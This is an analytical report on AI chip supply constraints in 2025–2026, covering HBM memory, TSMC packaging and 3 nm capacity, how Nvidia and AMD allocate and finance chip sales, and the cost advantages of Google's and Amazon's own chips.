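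The quarterly figures are also less reliable than the annual ones. The 97% for HBM depends on how much of Nvidia's stock of unfinished chips Epoch assigns to that quarter. Epoch checked its packaging estimates against JP Morgan's. Its estimate for Nvidia in 2024 was 187,000 wafers, close to JP Morgan's 192,000. Its estimate for Google in 2025 was 81,000, further below JP Morgan's 96,000, perhaps because JP Morgan included chips that Broadcom makes for other customers.

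Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI found that HBM rose from 52% of component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. These shares are uncertain by several percentage points either way. The four designers' total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase.

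### One quarter, worked through

Nvidia's B300 is the later version of Blackwell, with more memory. A simplified version of Epoch's method gives the number of B300s that each input would have allowed in the fourth quarter of 2025 if every factory involved had made parts only for that chip. The calculation assumes that 90% of packages work.

Packaging is the first limit on the number of chips. Analysts put TSMC's capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. A straight line between the midpoints gives about 200,000 wafers for the fourth quarter of 2025. A B300 has two logic dies of roughly 26 by 33 millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and eight HBM stacks, each 11 millimetres square. Together they fill a rectangle of about 55 by 52 millimetres, and about 16 of these fit on a round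 wafer. Packaging thus limits output for the quarter to about 2.9 million chips (200,000 × 16 × 0.9).

Each B300 also needs 288 gigabytes of HBM. At $15 a gigabyte, the memory costs $4,320, or $4,800 per working chip once the stacks lost in failed packages are included. Epoch estimates that the HBM market was worth $11.2 billion that quarter, which would have paid for the memory for about 2.3 million working chips.

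Logic was much more plentiful. Factories worldwide produced about 640,000 wafers in the 5 nm family. If 70% of the 65 dies on each wafer work, a wafer yields about 45 good dies. With two dies per chip and the same packaging losses, each wafer is enough for 20 finished chips.

| Input | World supply in the quarter | B300s per unit of supply | Most B300s possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $11.2 billion | 1 per $4,800 | 2.3 million |
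| CoWoS packaging | 200,000 wafers | 14 per wafer | 2.9 million |
| 5 nm logic | 640,000 wafers | 20 per wafer | 13 million |

Every chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the memory supply limited production to 2.3 million chips. TSMC could have packaged over half a million more, but there was no memory for them, and making more logic wafers would not have raised output.

The limits set by memory and packaging are so close that the assumed price of memory determines which is lower. If HBM cost less than about $12 a gigabyte, the same $11.2 billion would represent more memory, and packaging would be the limit. The assumed packaging yield can't change how the three inputs rank, because failed packages waste all of them in the same proportion.

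Epoch's estimates for the chips that designers actually made support the same conclusion. Those chips used 97% of the HBM supply, so designers could have made only about 3% more of the same mix before memory ran out. They used 84% of packaging capacity, which left room for 19% more. The supply of logic wafers would have allowed about ten times as many chips, but only if AI chip designers had taken every wafer used for phones, PCs and everything else.

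The 2.3 million hypothetical B300s would equal about 5.9 million H100e, more than the designers shipped that quarter. The difference is partly because much of the memory from late 2025 went into chips that shipped in 2026. Nvidia was also building up stock, and held $21.4 billion of parts and chips at the end of January.

The same arithmetic helps to explain why Nvidia's chip numbers stayed flat. A CoWoS wafer fits about 30 of its earlier H200 chips but only 16 B300s, so packaging capacity nearly doubled while supporting about the same number of chips. Memory was harder to get, because a B300 has twice as much HBM as an H200 and the HBM market grew by only half between the last quarters of 2024 and 2025. The four designers got enough by increasing their share of the world's HBM from about 64% in late 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling it ahead of US export controls, to 97% a year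 later. Their use of HBM therefore grew about 2.3-fold. Other buyers now have hardly any left for them to take, so their supply can grow only about as fast as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron expand.

### Where the limit lies in 2026

Memory was still the tightest input in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (May 2026) reports that all three HBM suppliers had effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls chip production "a binding constraint" on the growth of AI compute and says that demand had outrun many manufacturers' forecasts. Consistent with this, TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth from more than 30% in April to slightly more than 40% in July and about 44% in October.

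Logic wafers are less plentiful than in 2025 because AI chips are moving to 3 nm. The TPUv7 and the MI350 already use it, and Nvidia's Rubin will too. The supply of 3 nm wafers was about 445,000 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 640,000 for the 5 nm family. Apple alone probably uses more 3 nm wafers than all four AI chip designers combined.

Demand for 3 nm wafers could rise quickly as CoWoS capacity grows. Analysts expect that capacity to reach 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. At 100,000 wafers a month and 16 packages per wafer, TSMC could start 4.8 million packages a quarter. If each package contained two 3 nm dies as large as the B300's, a quarter's packages would need roughly 210,000 logic wafers, equal to nearly half of all the 3 nm wafers produced in the last quarter of 2025. HBM adds to this demand, because the bottom layer of some stacks also uses 3 nm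 logic, according to TrendForce, a market research firm.

TSMC's behaviour is the best evidence that 3 nm has become scarce. Its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April 2026 that the company doesn't normally add capacity to a process once it has reached its target, but that it was making an exception for 3 nm. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC was also converting some of its 5 nm lines to 3 nm, which is quicker than building a fab but reduces 5 nm output. UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026) reports that in October Wei still described the gap between supply and demand for AI chips as large.

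It seems likely that 3 nm logic has overtaken packaging as a constraint, or soon will. This is hard to confirm because Epoch's quarterly estimates end with 2025 and TSMC describes demand for both as strong. TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said in October that the company would make sure customers had enough CoWoS packaging capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Extra 3 nm output will take longer, since the first of TSMC's new 3 nm fabs won't start volume production until the first half of 2027.

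AI chip designers can get more logic by outbidding phone makers, an option they lack for memory. They can afford higher prices. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, roughly a sixth of what Nvidia charges for the version most customers buy. Doubling the price of HBM would add about $4,300 to the price of a B300, an increase of only about 10%. Akimitsu argues more generally that a higher price for one input in AI's supply chain barely affects the cost of the final product, so the real danger is losing the input altogether.

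Phone and PC makers have much thinner margins. Wei told investors in October that rising component prices were hurting consumer products and other price-sensitive markets. If phone sales weaken as a result, some 3 nm wafers may become available for AI chips sooner than TSMC's building plans suggest.

### Why a new fab adds no chips for years

TSMC plans to spend $60 to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and says that it will spend significantly more from 2026 to 2028 than in the previous three years. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) gives the October timetable for several new fabs. Combined with what Wei said in April, the programme for 3 nm looks like this:

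| New 3 nm fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (announced by April 2026) | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, further fab (announced in October 2026) | First half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, Japan, second fab | 2028 |

None of these will help with the shortage of 2026. TSMC had finished the Arizona fab's building by April 2026, but engineers were still moving in and installing machines in October. Volume production won't start until July 2027 at the earliest, which is slightly ahead of schedule but at least 14 months after the building was complete. It takes so long because engineers have to adjust all of a fab's many machines until the whole sequence produces working dies at an acceptable yield.

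Production then starts at low volume and increases gradually. Based on Epoch's figure of 16 weeks from logic to shipment, even the first wafers from Arizona won't reach customers as finished AI chips until late 2027. The additional Tainan fab has the advantage of joining a large existing cluster, but its chips won't reach customers until at least spring 2028. A lab that wants more chips in 2027 therefore depends mostly on fabs that TSMC decided to build before the shortage began.

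TSMC could have ordered more, and some of its customers might reasonably complain that it was too cautious. Its planned spending for all of 2026 is only a little more than the $52.3 to $54.3 billion in sales it expects in the fourth quarter. In October it raised its sales forecast but left the spending plan unchanged. However, TSMC would bear most of the loss if AI demand fell, which is the risk that Heim described. Builders and equipment makers may also be unable to work any faster, in which case a larger budget for 2026 would have achieved little.

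TSMC has also begun production at 2 nm, which made up 8% of its sales in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second. Wei expects 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027. Phone makers usually move to the newest process first, so this expansion could free some 3 nm wafers for AI chips.

### How the memory makers can expand

The memory makers have already expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly HBM sales rose from $2.5 billion in early 2024 to $11.2 billion in late 2025. HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and part of the growth came from manufacturers switching existing DRAM capacity to HBM. At SK Hynix, HBM went from about 30% of DRAM revenue to 40% in one quarter of 2024.

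Memory makers can shift only so much production from ordinary memory to HBM, because phones, PCs and the servers in AI data centres need ordinary memory too. Every wafer that goes to HBM makes ordinary memory scarcer and more expensive, which makes further shifts less attractive. Beyond a certain point, the companies need new factories, which take years to build, as logic fabs do.

Epoch AI reports that some major customers were worried enough to offer to pay for SK Hynix's expansion, including new production lines and EUV machines. These offers suggest that the customers expect a long shortage, since they wouldn't need a new line if memory were about to become plentiful. The offers also reduce SK Hynix's risk of being left with an idle factory, which is one of the main reasons memory makers hold back from expanding, but they do little to shorten construction time.

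Memory makers and logic makers buy their EUV machines from the same company, ASML. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview, Patel predicts that ASML will be the main limit on the growth of AI compute by 2030. If so, spending to speed up HBM production could slow down logic production, or the reverse.

### Intel, Samsung and Terafab

Intel and Samsung are the main alternatives to TSMC, and Intel already competes with it in packaging. Intel's EMIB method connects the logic and memory with small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. Wei acknowledged in October that competitors could offer attractive terms in some cases, but said that CoWoS remained customers' first choice. More packaging from Intel would have helped a lot in early 2025, when CoWoS was the tightest input. It would help less now, because a chip needs just as much HBM whether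 Intel or TSMC packages it.

Companies other than TSMC could supply more logic than TSMC's dominance suggests. Epoch AI assumes that they have about 10% of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below, which came to roughly 110,000 wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At 20 chips per wafer, as in the B300 example, those wafers would supply the logic for about 2.2 million chips, nearly as many as the world's HBM allowed.

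In practice, AI chip designers can't easily switch to Intel or Samsung. Other companies are already using much of that capacity, and the example assumes that Intel and Samsung achieve the same yields as TSMC. A designer would also have to adapt its chip to a different manufacturing process. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, says TSMC's 3 nm process has no competition among companies that manufacture chips for others. Samsung's HBM matters more to the AI industry today than its logic chips do.

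The most ambitious proposal is Terafab, the huge chip factory that Elon Musk wants to build in Texas. In October 2026, TSMC's Wei said the company was looking at places to expand in the United States beyond Arizona, had sent a team to assess Texas, and was talking with Terafab. He added that TSMC did not want to leave business to others. TSMC's experience would make the project much more credible, but the talks were at an early stage, and Arizona shows how long the work takes even after a building is finished. Terafab is therefore unlikely to produce AI chips in quantity before TSMC's own 2028 fabs do, and it would need EUV machines and HBM from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

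## How do Nvidia and AMD decide who gets their chips?

Nvidia and AMD are merchant suppliers, which means they design AI chips, pay other companies to make them, and sell them to any buyer the export rules allow. They have to reserve wafers, memory and packaging long before the chips are ready, and they bear the loss if customers then want fewer chips than expected. In return, they keep a large part of the price. When orders exceed supply, they decide which customers wait.

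In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 74.8%. Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of shipments. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* quotes Colette Kress, the finance chief, who was then also acting chief executive, describing demand as "far exceeding supply".

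### Reserving supply in advance

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers have grown much faster than its sales. They rose from $4.9 billion in January 2023 to $95.2 billion in January 2026, according to Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*, and reached $390 billion in October. The October figure uses a somewhat broader definition, but that can hardly explain a fourfold rise in nine months.

About $203 billion of the total falls in Nvidia's 2028 financial year, which starts in late January 2027. That would cover roughly all the production costs of meeting the company's own forecast. Its revenue should be about $424 billion this year, and it expects that to grow 75%, to about $741 billion. At its forecast gross margin of 72 to 73%, those products would cost around $204 billion to make. This comparison is approximate because parts arrive months before the finished chips are sold. Still, if revenue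 grew by only 25%, Nvidia would have ordered about $57 billion too much.

Nvidia could absorb that loss, since its gross profit in such a year would still be about $380 billion. The newsvendor rule helps explain why it takes the risk. With a 75% margin, Nvidia loses 75 cents of profit on each dollar of sales it can't supply and 25 cents on parts for each dollar of expected sales that doesn't come, so it should order enough for about the 75th percentile of demand. AMD's gross margin was 54% in the third quarter, according to the German finance site Aktiencheck's *AMD* (2026), so by the same rule it should order for only about the 54th percentile. Both percentiles assume that unsold parts become worthless.

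Most of Nvidia's new commitments are for memory, the input in shortest supply. Between April and October 2026 its commitments grew by $271 billion. If memory made up only half of that, Nvidia ordered about $135 billion of it, nearly four times the value of the 2025 HBM market. These orders cover several years, include other kinds of memory and reflect higher prices, but they must leave less HBM for AMD, Google and Amazon. Nvidia also pays for its suppliers' expansion. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* reports agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor. It also says that Kinsus will expand its capacity for Nvidia's substrates, the boards beneath the chips, to more than 3.5 times the current level.

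Nvidia's inventory of parts and finished goods has grown more slowly, from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $31.6 billion in July. The July figure was about what the company used over the next three months, so it doesn't suggest a pile of unsold chips. The risk is mostly in parts that suppliers haven't delivered yet. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 over its unsold H20 chips for China, when its commitments were less than a tenth of what they are now.

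### Who buys Nvidia's chips

Nvidia divides its data centre customers into hyperscalers and everyone else. The second group includes AI labs, industrial companies, governments and neoclouds (smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that specialise in renting out AI chips). The table combines figures from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* and Libnanews' *Nvidia*.

| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers ($bn) | Other customers ($bn) | Other customers' share |
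|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 24.2 | 16.9 | 41% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| April 2026 | 43.1 | 32.2 | 43% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

A handful of hyperscalers account for slightly over half of data centre revenue. News reports in November emphasised that sales to other customers had grown 195% in a year, against 71% for hyperscalers. However, October 2025 was an unusually good quarter for hyperscalers, and the other customers' share has risen by only three percentage points since July 2025.

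The division also understates hyperscalers' use of the hardware, because they rent from neoclouds too. Nvidia lists this renting as one reason the second group grew.

Nvidia discloses that three direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of its total revenue in the latest quarter. These aren't necessarily the three largest users of its chips. Libnanews points out that a direct customer may be a company that builds servers for several cloud providers.

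### The queue

According to SemiWiki, Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview that Nvidia starts with customers' forecasts and purchase orders, checks whether their data centres are ready, and then fills orders first come, first served. A customer whose building isn't finished may have to wait while Nvidia supplies someone who can use the chips immediately. Huang denied that Nvidia sells to the highest bidder or raises a price after quoting it.

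Nvidia is honouring old prices even though its parts now cost more. Partly for that reason, it expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. On $130 billion of revenue, the fall would reduce gross profit by about $4 billion, though some of that comes from the changeover to Rubin. Nvidia plans to revise its prices for the following financial year.

Fixed prices make a place in the queue valuable. When GPU rental prices rose in 2026, a cloud company that got chips at the old price could keep the difference. Nvidia could have taken more of that money by auctioning its chips. Web Directions' *Jensen Huang* summarises Huang's reason for not doing so as customers valuing dependable prices and long relationships. Nvidia may also worry that higher prices would push hyperscalers to use more of their own chips. When an analyst asked in November whether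 Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from such chips, Kress avoided a direct answer.

Outsiders can't check whether Nvidia follows the queue, and the rule leaves it considerable discretion. Nvidia's staff judge which forecasts are believable and which sites are ready. The company can also help a customer become ready, for example by guaranteeing the lease on a data centre, and so move that customer forward without breaking the rule.

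### Does Nvidia favour smaller cloud companies?

Nvidia has a reason to want more buyers. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta are big enough to bargain hard, and all of them are developing chips that could replace Nvidia's. CoreWeave has no chip of its own, so it can't threaten to switch to one. *Nvidia in the AI cloud cooperation and competition* quotes Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, as saying that Nvidia had been working to create competition for its large customers so that it wouldn't depend on them.

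Luria inferred a motive from Nvidia's behaviour. The most direct evidence about chips themselves dates from 2023, when H100s were scarce. Sacra's *CoreWeave Nvidia access advantage* cites industry reports that Nvidia directed some of the supply to CoreWeave and Lambda, another small cloud company, as alternatives to the big clouds. Nvidia was also an investor in CoreWeave. But CoreWeave could install large numbers of chips quickly, so Huang's rule might have produced the same allocation.

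Hyperscalers seem to take the possibility of retaliation seriously. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon and Google tip off Jensen Huang before announcing AI chips* describes a report that both companies warn Huang before announcing their own new chips, because he controls so much of their supply and they don't want to surprise him. That shows how much they depend on Nvidia, but it isn't evidence that Nvidia has ever punished anyone.

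Sales figures give little sign that Nvidia is holding chips back from hyperscalers, whose purchases grew by 23% in the latest quarter, compared with 18% for other customers. Hyperscalers also have advantages under Huang's rule. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* reports that they order Nvidia chips years ahead, and Nvidia says they had Rubin systems in production about a month after receiving them. It seems most likely that Nvidia supplies hyperscalers roughly according to Huang's rule and supports smaller companies mainly with money.

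### Equity, warrants and guarantees

Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius. Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, puts Nvidia's equity in AI startups and neoclouds at $101 billion. The table shows some of the larger agreements through which Nvidia and AMD help customers buy or house their chips.

| Supplier and customer | Capacity | What the supplier provides |
|---|---|---|
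| Nvidia and CoreWeave, September 2025 | – | A promise to buy up to $6.3bn of unused capacity over seven years |
| Nvidia and OpenAI, August 2026 | About 4.25 GW | Guarantees of up to $105bn on data centre leases |
| AMD and OpenAI, October 2025 | 6 GW | A warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| AMD and Meta, February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | A warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| AMD and Anthropic, July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | An investment of up to $5bn in Anthropic |

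Nvidia's guarantees for OpenAI cover nine buildings in Ohio that the developer SB Energy will lease to OpenAI for 20 years. If OpenAI stops paying, Nvidia has to cover the lease. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) explains that each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready, which will first happen in Nvidia's 2029 financial year. Nvidia's exposure then rises as more buildings open and falls as OpenAI pays. With limited exceptions, the buildings may contain only Nvidia's hardware.

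Nvidia estimates that filling the campus once with its chips would bring in $150 to $200 billion of revenue. At its current margin, the gross profit would exceed the most it could lose on the guarantees. This comparison overstates the deal's benefit, because while chips are scarce, Nvidia could sell the same ones to somebody else without guaranteeing anything. The guarantees are worth more to Nvidia if supply catches up with demand, since OpenAI would then have a reason to keep filling the campus with Nvidia's chips. But OpenAI is most likely to default in a slump, when Nvidia's other sales would be falling too.

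Nvidia says that neoclouds and labs are growing faster than their credit allows, and that land, power and buildings have become the next bottleneck. It has therefore made commitments of up to $32 billion to neoclouds. Realtid reports that Nvidia promises to pay for part of a data centre's capacity whether or not anyone uses it, which helps the owner borrow, and then takes a share of rental income above a set minimum. Nvidia may reduce or cancel some commitments if the neocloud fails to raise the money or install the chips on time, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*.

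AMD has had to offer more to win its largest customers, including warrants, which are rights to acquire its shares on set terms. OpenAI's warrant starts to vest, or become usable, when OpenAI deploys its first gigawatt, and the rest vests as its purchases approach 6 GW (AMD, 2025). Vesting also requires AMD's share price and OpenAI's own work to reach certain targets. Meta's warrant has similar terms (AMD, 2026).

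This kind of warrant works like a volume discount that AMD's shareholders pay for. Before subtracting any exercise price, OpenAI's full warrant is worth $16 billion for every $100 of AMD's share price. AMD expected "tens of billions of dollars" of revenue from the agreement, so the discount could be a large part of the price. Together, the two warrants equal roughly a fifth of AMD's stock. In the third quarter of 2026, a change in the value of AMD's warrant liability reduced its profit by $1.1 billion.

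In the agreement with Anthropic, AMD is the one that receives shares, in return for an investment. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* reports that AMD will supply capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion. AMD's investment could pay for up to about a quarter of the first $20 billion.

### Is the money circular?

Critics say that these deals make demand for chips look stronger than it is. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a lab that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia records $10 billion of sales, but the money was its own. At a 75% margin, the chips cost $2.5 billion to make, and Nvidia now owns $10 billion of the lab's shares. This works well if the lab's products eventually earn enough to justify the share price. If they don't, Nvidia loses the value of its investment and a customer.

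The investor Michael Burry, who has disclosed bets against Nvidia's stock, has called its arrangements circular. In a seven-page memo, Nvidia rejected comparisons with past accounting frauds and pointed out that its customers paid in 53 days on average. The average fell to 45 days in April 2026 but rose to 60 in July, which weakens that defence. It rose because Nvidia gave some customers longer to pay for large orders. Those customers had good credit ratings, so the increase isn't a sign that struggling neoclouds have stopped paying.

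Nvidia's direct investments are too small to explain most of its sales. As of July, it had committed to invest $18 billion over the rest of its financial year. Even if the recipients immediately spent all of that on Nvidia's chips, it would be about 7% of the company's expected revenue for those six months. Some labs also earn enough from customers to cover their compute bills, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

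Credit is a bigger concern. Nvidia's guarantees could cost it up to $118 billion in total, and in August it presented letters of intent with six financial companies for $500 billion in customer financing. Lex, the *Financial Times* column, calls the arrangements "back-to-back" rather than circular, according to Realtid. In a back-to-back deal, each party relies on the next one to pay. Nvidia's current sales are real in that sense, but it would lose much more in a slump than it would have two years ago.

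AMD faces the same charge. The Decoder's *Anthropic will deploy 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs for Claude* notes critics' complaint that chip companies fund labs which then spend the money on their chips. AMD says the deals align its interests with its customers'. The warrants do depend on actual purchases, so OpenAI gets none of the shares if it never deploys the first gigawatt. That protects AMD from giving away stock for nothing, but it doesn't help outsiders judge how many chips OpenAI would have bought without the warrant.

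### CUDA and networking

AMD has to offer such terms partly because switching to its chips takes work. CUDA is Nvidia's set of programming tools and libraries for its GPUs. Developers have built a lot of software on it over nearly two decades, and most AI engineers know how to use it. Labs also write kernels, small programs that each handle one part of a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip may run slowly, or not at all, on an AMD chip. Huang argues that even hyperscalers that write their own kernels benefit from CUDA, because Nvidia's engineers help them get more work out of each chip.

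In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis argued that the "CUDA moat" was never really about CUDA, and that labs also design their models around particular hardware. The Chinese lab DeepSeek, for example, chose the size of its model's "experts", the sections that switch on for different inputs, to suit Nvidia's H100 generation. That model runs poorly on Google's TPUs, and translating the code wouldn't fix this because the design itself fits one kind of chip better than another.

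AMD says that it and Anthropic plan to use Claude to improve ROCm, AMD's alternative to CUDA, and to tune programs for AMD's chips. If AI models can write good kernels cheaply, CUDA will matter less, and a lab with strong coding models will be among the first to benefit. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. But Nvidia can also use AI to improve its software. In the November MLPerf round, software updates sped up training at least as much on Nvidia's chips as on AMD's.

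Networking gives Nvidia another advantage. Large models don't fit on one chip, so dozens of chips must constantly exchange results, and a slow connection leaves them idle. Nvidia's NVLink connects the 72 chips in a Blackwell rack so that they work almost as one chip. Nvidia's networking revenue reached $8.2 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, 162% more than a year earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Customers were buying NVLink as part of complete systems, which makes it harder for a rival to win them with a good chip alone.

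AMD competes with Nvidia's 72-chip racks by selling Helios, a complete rack built around its MI450 chips. Helios began shipping in the third quarter of 2026, more than a year after Nvidia started selling its racks. Meta said in late October that its first Helios racks were running.

### How much AMD can supply

AMD is still a small supplier. Its data centre revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $8.5 billion, about 8% of Nvidia's. AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. Its AI chip shipments in late 2025 also provided about 8% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) attributes most of AMD's AI chips to Meta and Microsoft, relying mainly on estimates from 2024.

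OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have since agreed to take up to 14 GW of AMD chips between them, so most of AMD's next chips will probably go to these three companies. AMD can deliver them only if it gets enough wafers, packaging and memory. DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi* reports that the company is trying to secure all three for 2027.

AMD expects its total revenue to grow by more than 80% in 2027 and the data centre share to rise from 64% to over 80%, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)*. Its data centre revenue would then grow about 2.25-fold. If Nvidia's data centre revenue grew by 75%, the rate Nvidia forecasts for the whole company, AMD's would rise only from 8% to about 10% of Nvidia's. AMD could matter much more to a single lab. The first gigawatt it has promised OpenAI equals more than half the capacity OpenAI had online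 at the end of 2025.

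## What do Google and Amazon gain by designing their own chips?

Google and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, but they also design their own AI chips, mainly for data centres they run. This lets them avoid paying Nvidia's margin of about 75% on those chips. They still need TSMC's wafers and packaging and the same high-bandwidth memory as everyone else, so they can't avoid the shortage.

### Who does the design work

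Broadcom does the physical design of Google's TPUs, buys the wafers, memory and packaging, and sells Google the finished chips. Epoch AI estimates Broadcom's gross margin at about 60%, with a plausible range of 50 to 65%. The evidence is indirect, but in early 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion that the margin was only 45 to 50%.

Amazon does more of the work on its chips itself than Google does. It owns Annapurna Labs, which designs its Trainium chips, and hires Marvell and Alchip for part of the job. These two outside firms reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from Google's TPU. UDN reports that the next generation, Trainium4, will support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection that other companies can build into their own products.

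Google can switch to new chips quickly, probably because it is its own largest customer. Epoch believes that TPU production lines switch from one generation to the next with very little overlap, while Nvidia and AMD take several quarters. The line that made the v5e, one of Google's small TPUs, switched to its successor, the v6e, in late 2024.

Neither company controls how many chips it gets. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that each chip designer gets a limited yearly allocation from the manufacturer they all share, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, named TSMC's capacity as one of the main obstacles.

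Designing a chip gives a company its own allocation at TSMC, on top of the chips it can buy from Nvidia. But while high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is short, those extra chips mostly mean fewer chips for other buyers, and some designs use memory less efficiently than others. The B200 chip inside Nvidia's GB200 has twice as much memory as a Trainium2 but nearly four times the rated speed, so a gigabyte of HBM supports about half as much peak computing power in a Trainium2. This comparison understates Trainium2's usefulness for inference, where memory matters more.

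### What an H100-equivalent costs

The cost of computing power from each supplier depends on three numbers:

price per H100e = component cost ÷ (1 − supplier's margin) ÷ H100e per chip

The parts of a TPUv7 cost $4,600 to $5,500. If Broadcom earns a 60% margin, the midpoint of $5,050 implies a price of about $12,600, close to Epoch AI's median estimate of $12,000. At the median estimate, Google pays about $5,100 per H100e, since each chip counts as 2.33 H100e.

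The parts of a B200 cost about $6,400. At a 75% margin, the chip would sell for $25,600, or $10,100 per H100e. Customers pay around $37,000 for the GB200 version, or $14,600 per H100e, partly because that price includes a share of an ordinary processor and other server parts. The Trainium2 figure comes from SemiAnalysis, which estimates that each chip costs Amazon about $4,000.

| Chip | Component cost | Price paid | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
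|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUv6e | $1,750 | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPUv7 | $5,050 | $12,000 | 2.33 | $5,100 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | – | $4,000 | 0.66 | $6,100 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $6,400 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |

Google pays less for its own chips because Broadcom keeps roughly $7,000 on each TPUv7, while Nvidia keeps something like $19,000 to $30,000 on each GB200. Google's chip is only slightly cheaper to make, with components that cost about $2,200 per H100-equivalent, compared with $2,500 for Nvidia's.

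These prices are rough. One research firm put the TPUv7 at only $8,000, and Epoch's range goes up to $14,700. But even $14,700 works out to $6,300 per H100e, well below the lower of the two Nvidia figures.

Epoch estimates that Google spent about $12 billion on TPUs in 2025. At the prices above, the same computing power from Nvidia would have cost between $24 billion and $40 billion, so Google saved perhaps $12 billion to $28 billion. Its total capital spending that year was a little over $90 billion. Nvidia might have given such a large buyer a discount, but it might also have had too few chips to sell.

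Nvidia could match Google's $5,100 per H100e by selling a GB200 for about $13,000, which is still twice what the components cost. It has little reason to do so while customers are queuing at the current price.

### Design, power and software

The table leaves out the cost of designing the chips, which is roughly the same however many a company makes. If one generation costs $2 billion to design, that adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip when the company makes 2 million, but $40,000, more than the price of a GB200, when it makes only 50,000. A TPUv7 costs Google about $22,000 less than the same computing power from Nvidia, so a $2 billion design would pay for itself after roughly 90,000 chips, a number of TPUs that Broadcom ships in under two weeks.

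Companies pay for electricity and buildings whoever designed the chips, and these costs matter more for chips that use more power. Suppose each watt of IT power costs $8 over five years, including a share of the building. A GB200 needs about 830 watts per H100e, and a Trainium2 needs about 1,330. The TPUv7 would need about 720 if the equipment around it uses as much power relative to the chip as it does for the other two.

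| Chip | Price per H100e | Power and building per H100e | Total | Saving compared with GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7 | $5,100 | $5,700 | $10,900 | 49% |
| Trainium2 | $6,100 | $10,600 | $16,700 | 21% |
| GB200 | $14,600 | $6,600 | $21,200 | – |

On purchase price alone, Trainium2's saving was 58%. Google keeps most of its advantage because the TPUv7 is about as power-efficient as Nvidia's chip.

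SemiAnalysis found a similar pattern for Amazon's newer chip, Trainium3. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie* reports the firm's estimate that a Trainium3 costs $20,000 to $25,000 and Nvidia's GB200 costs $53,000. These figures are much higher than those in the first table, presumably because they include more of the surrounding system. After SemiAnalysis accounted for running costs and performance in practice, Amazon's advantage fell to about 14%, mainly because Trainium3's rated speed is only about half the GB200's. Matching one GB200 therefore takes about two Trainium3s, which together cost nearly as much.

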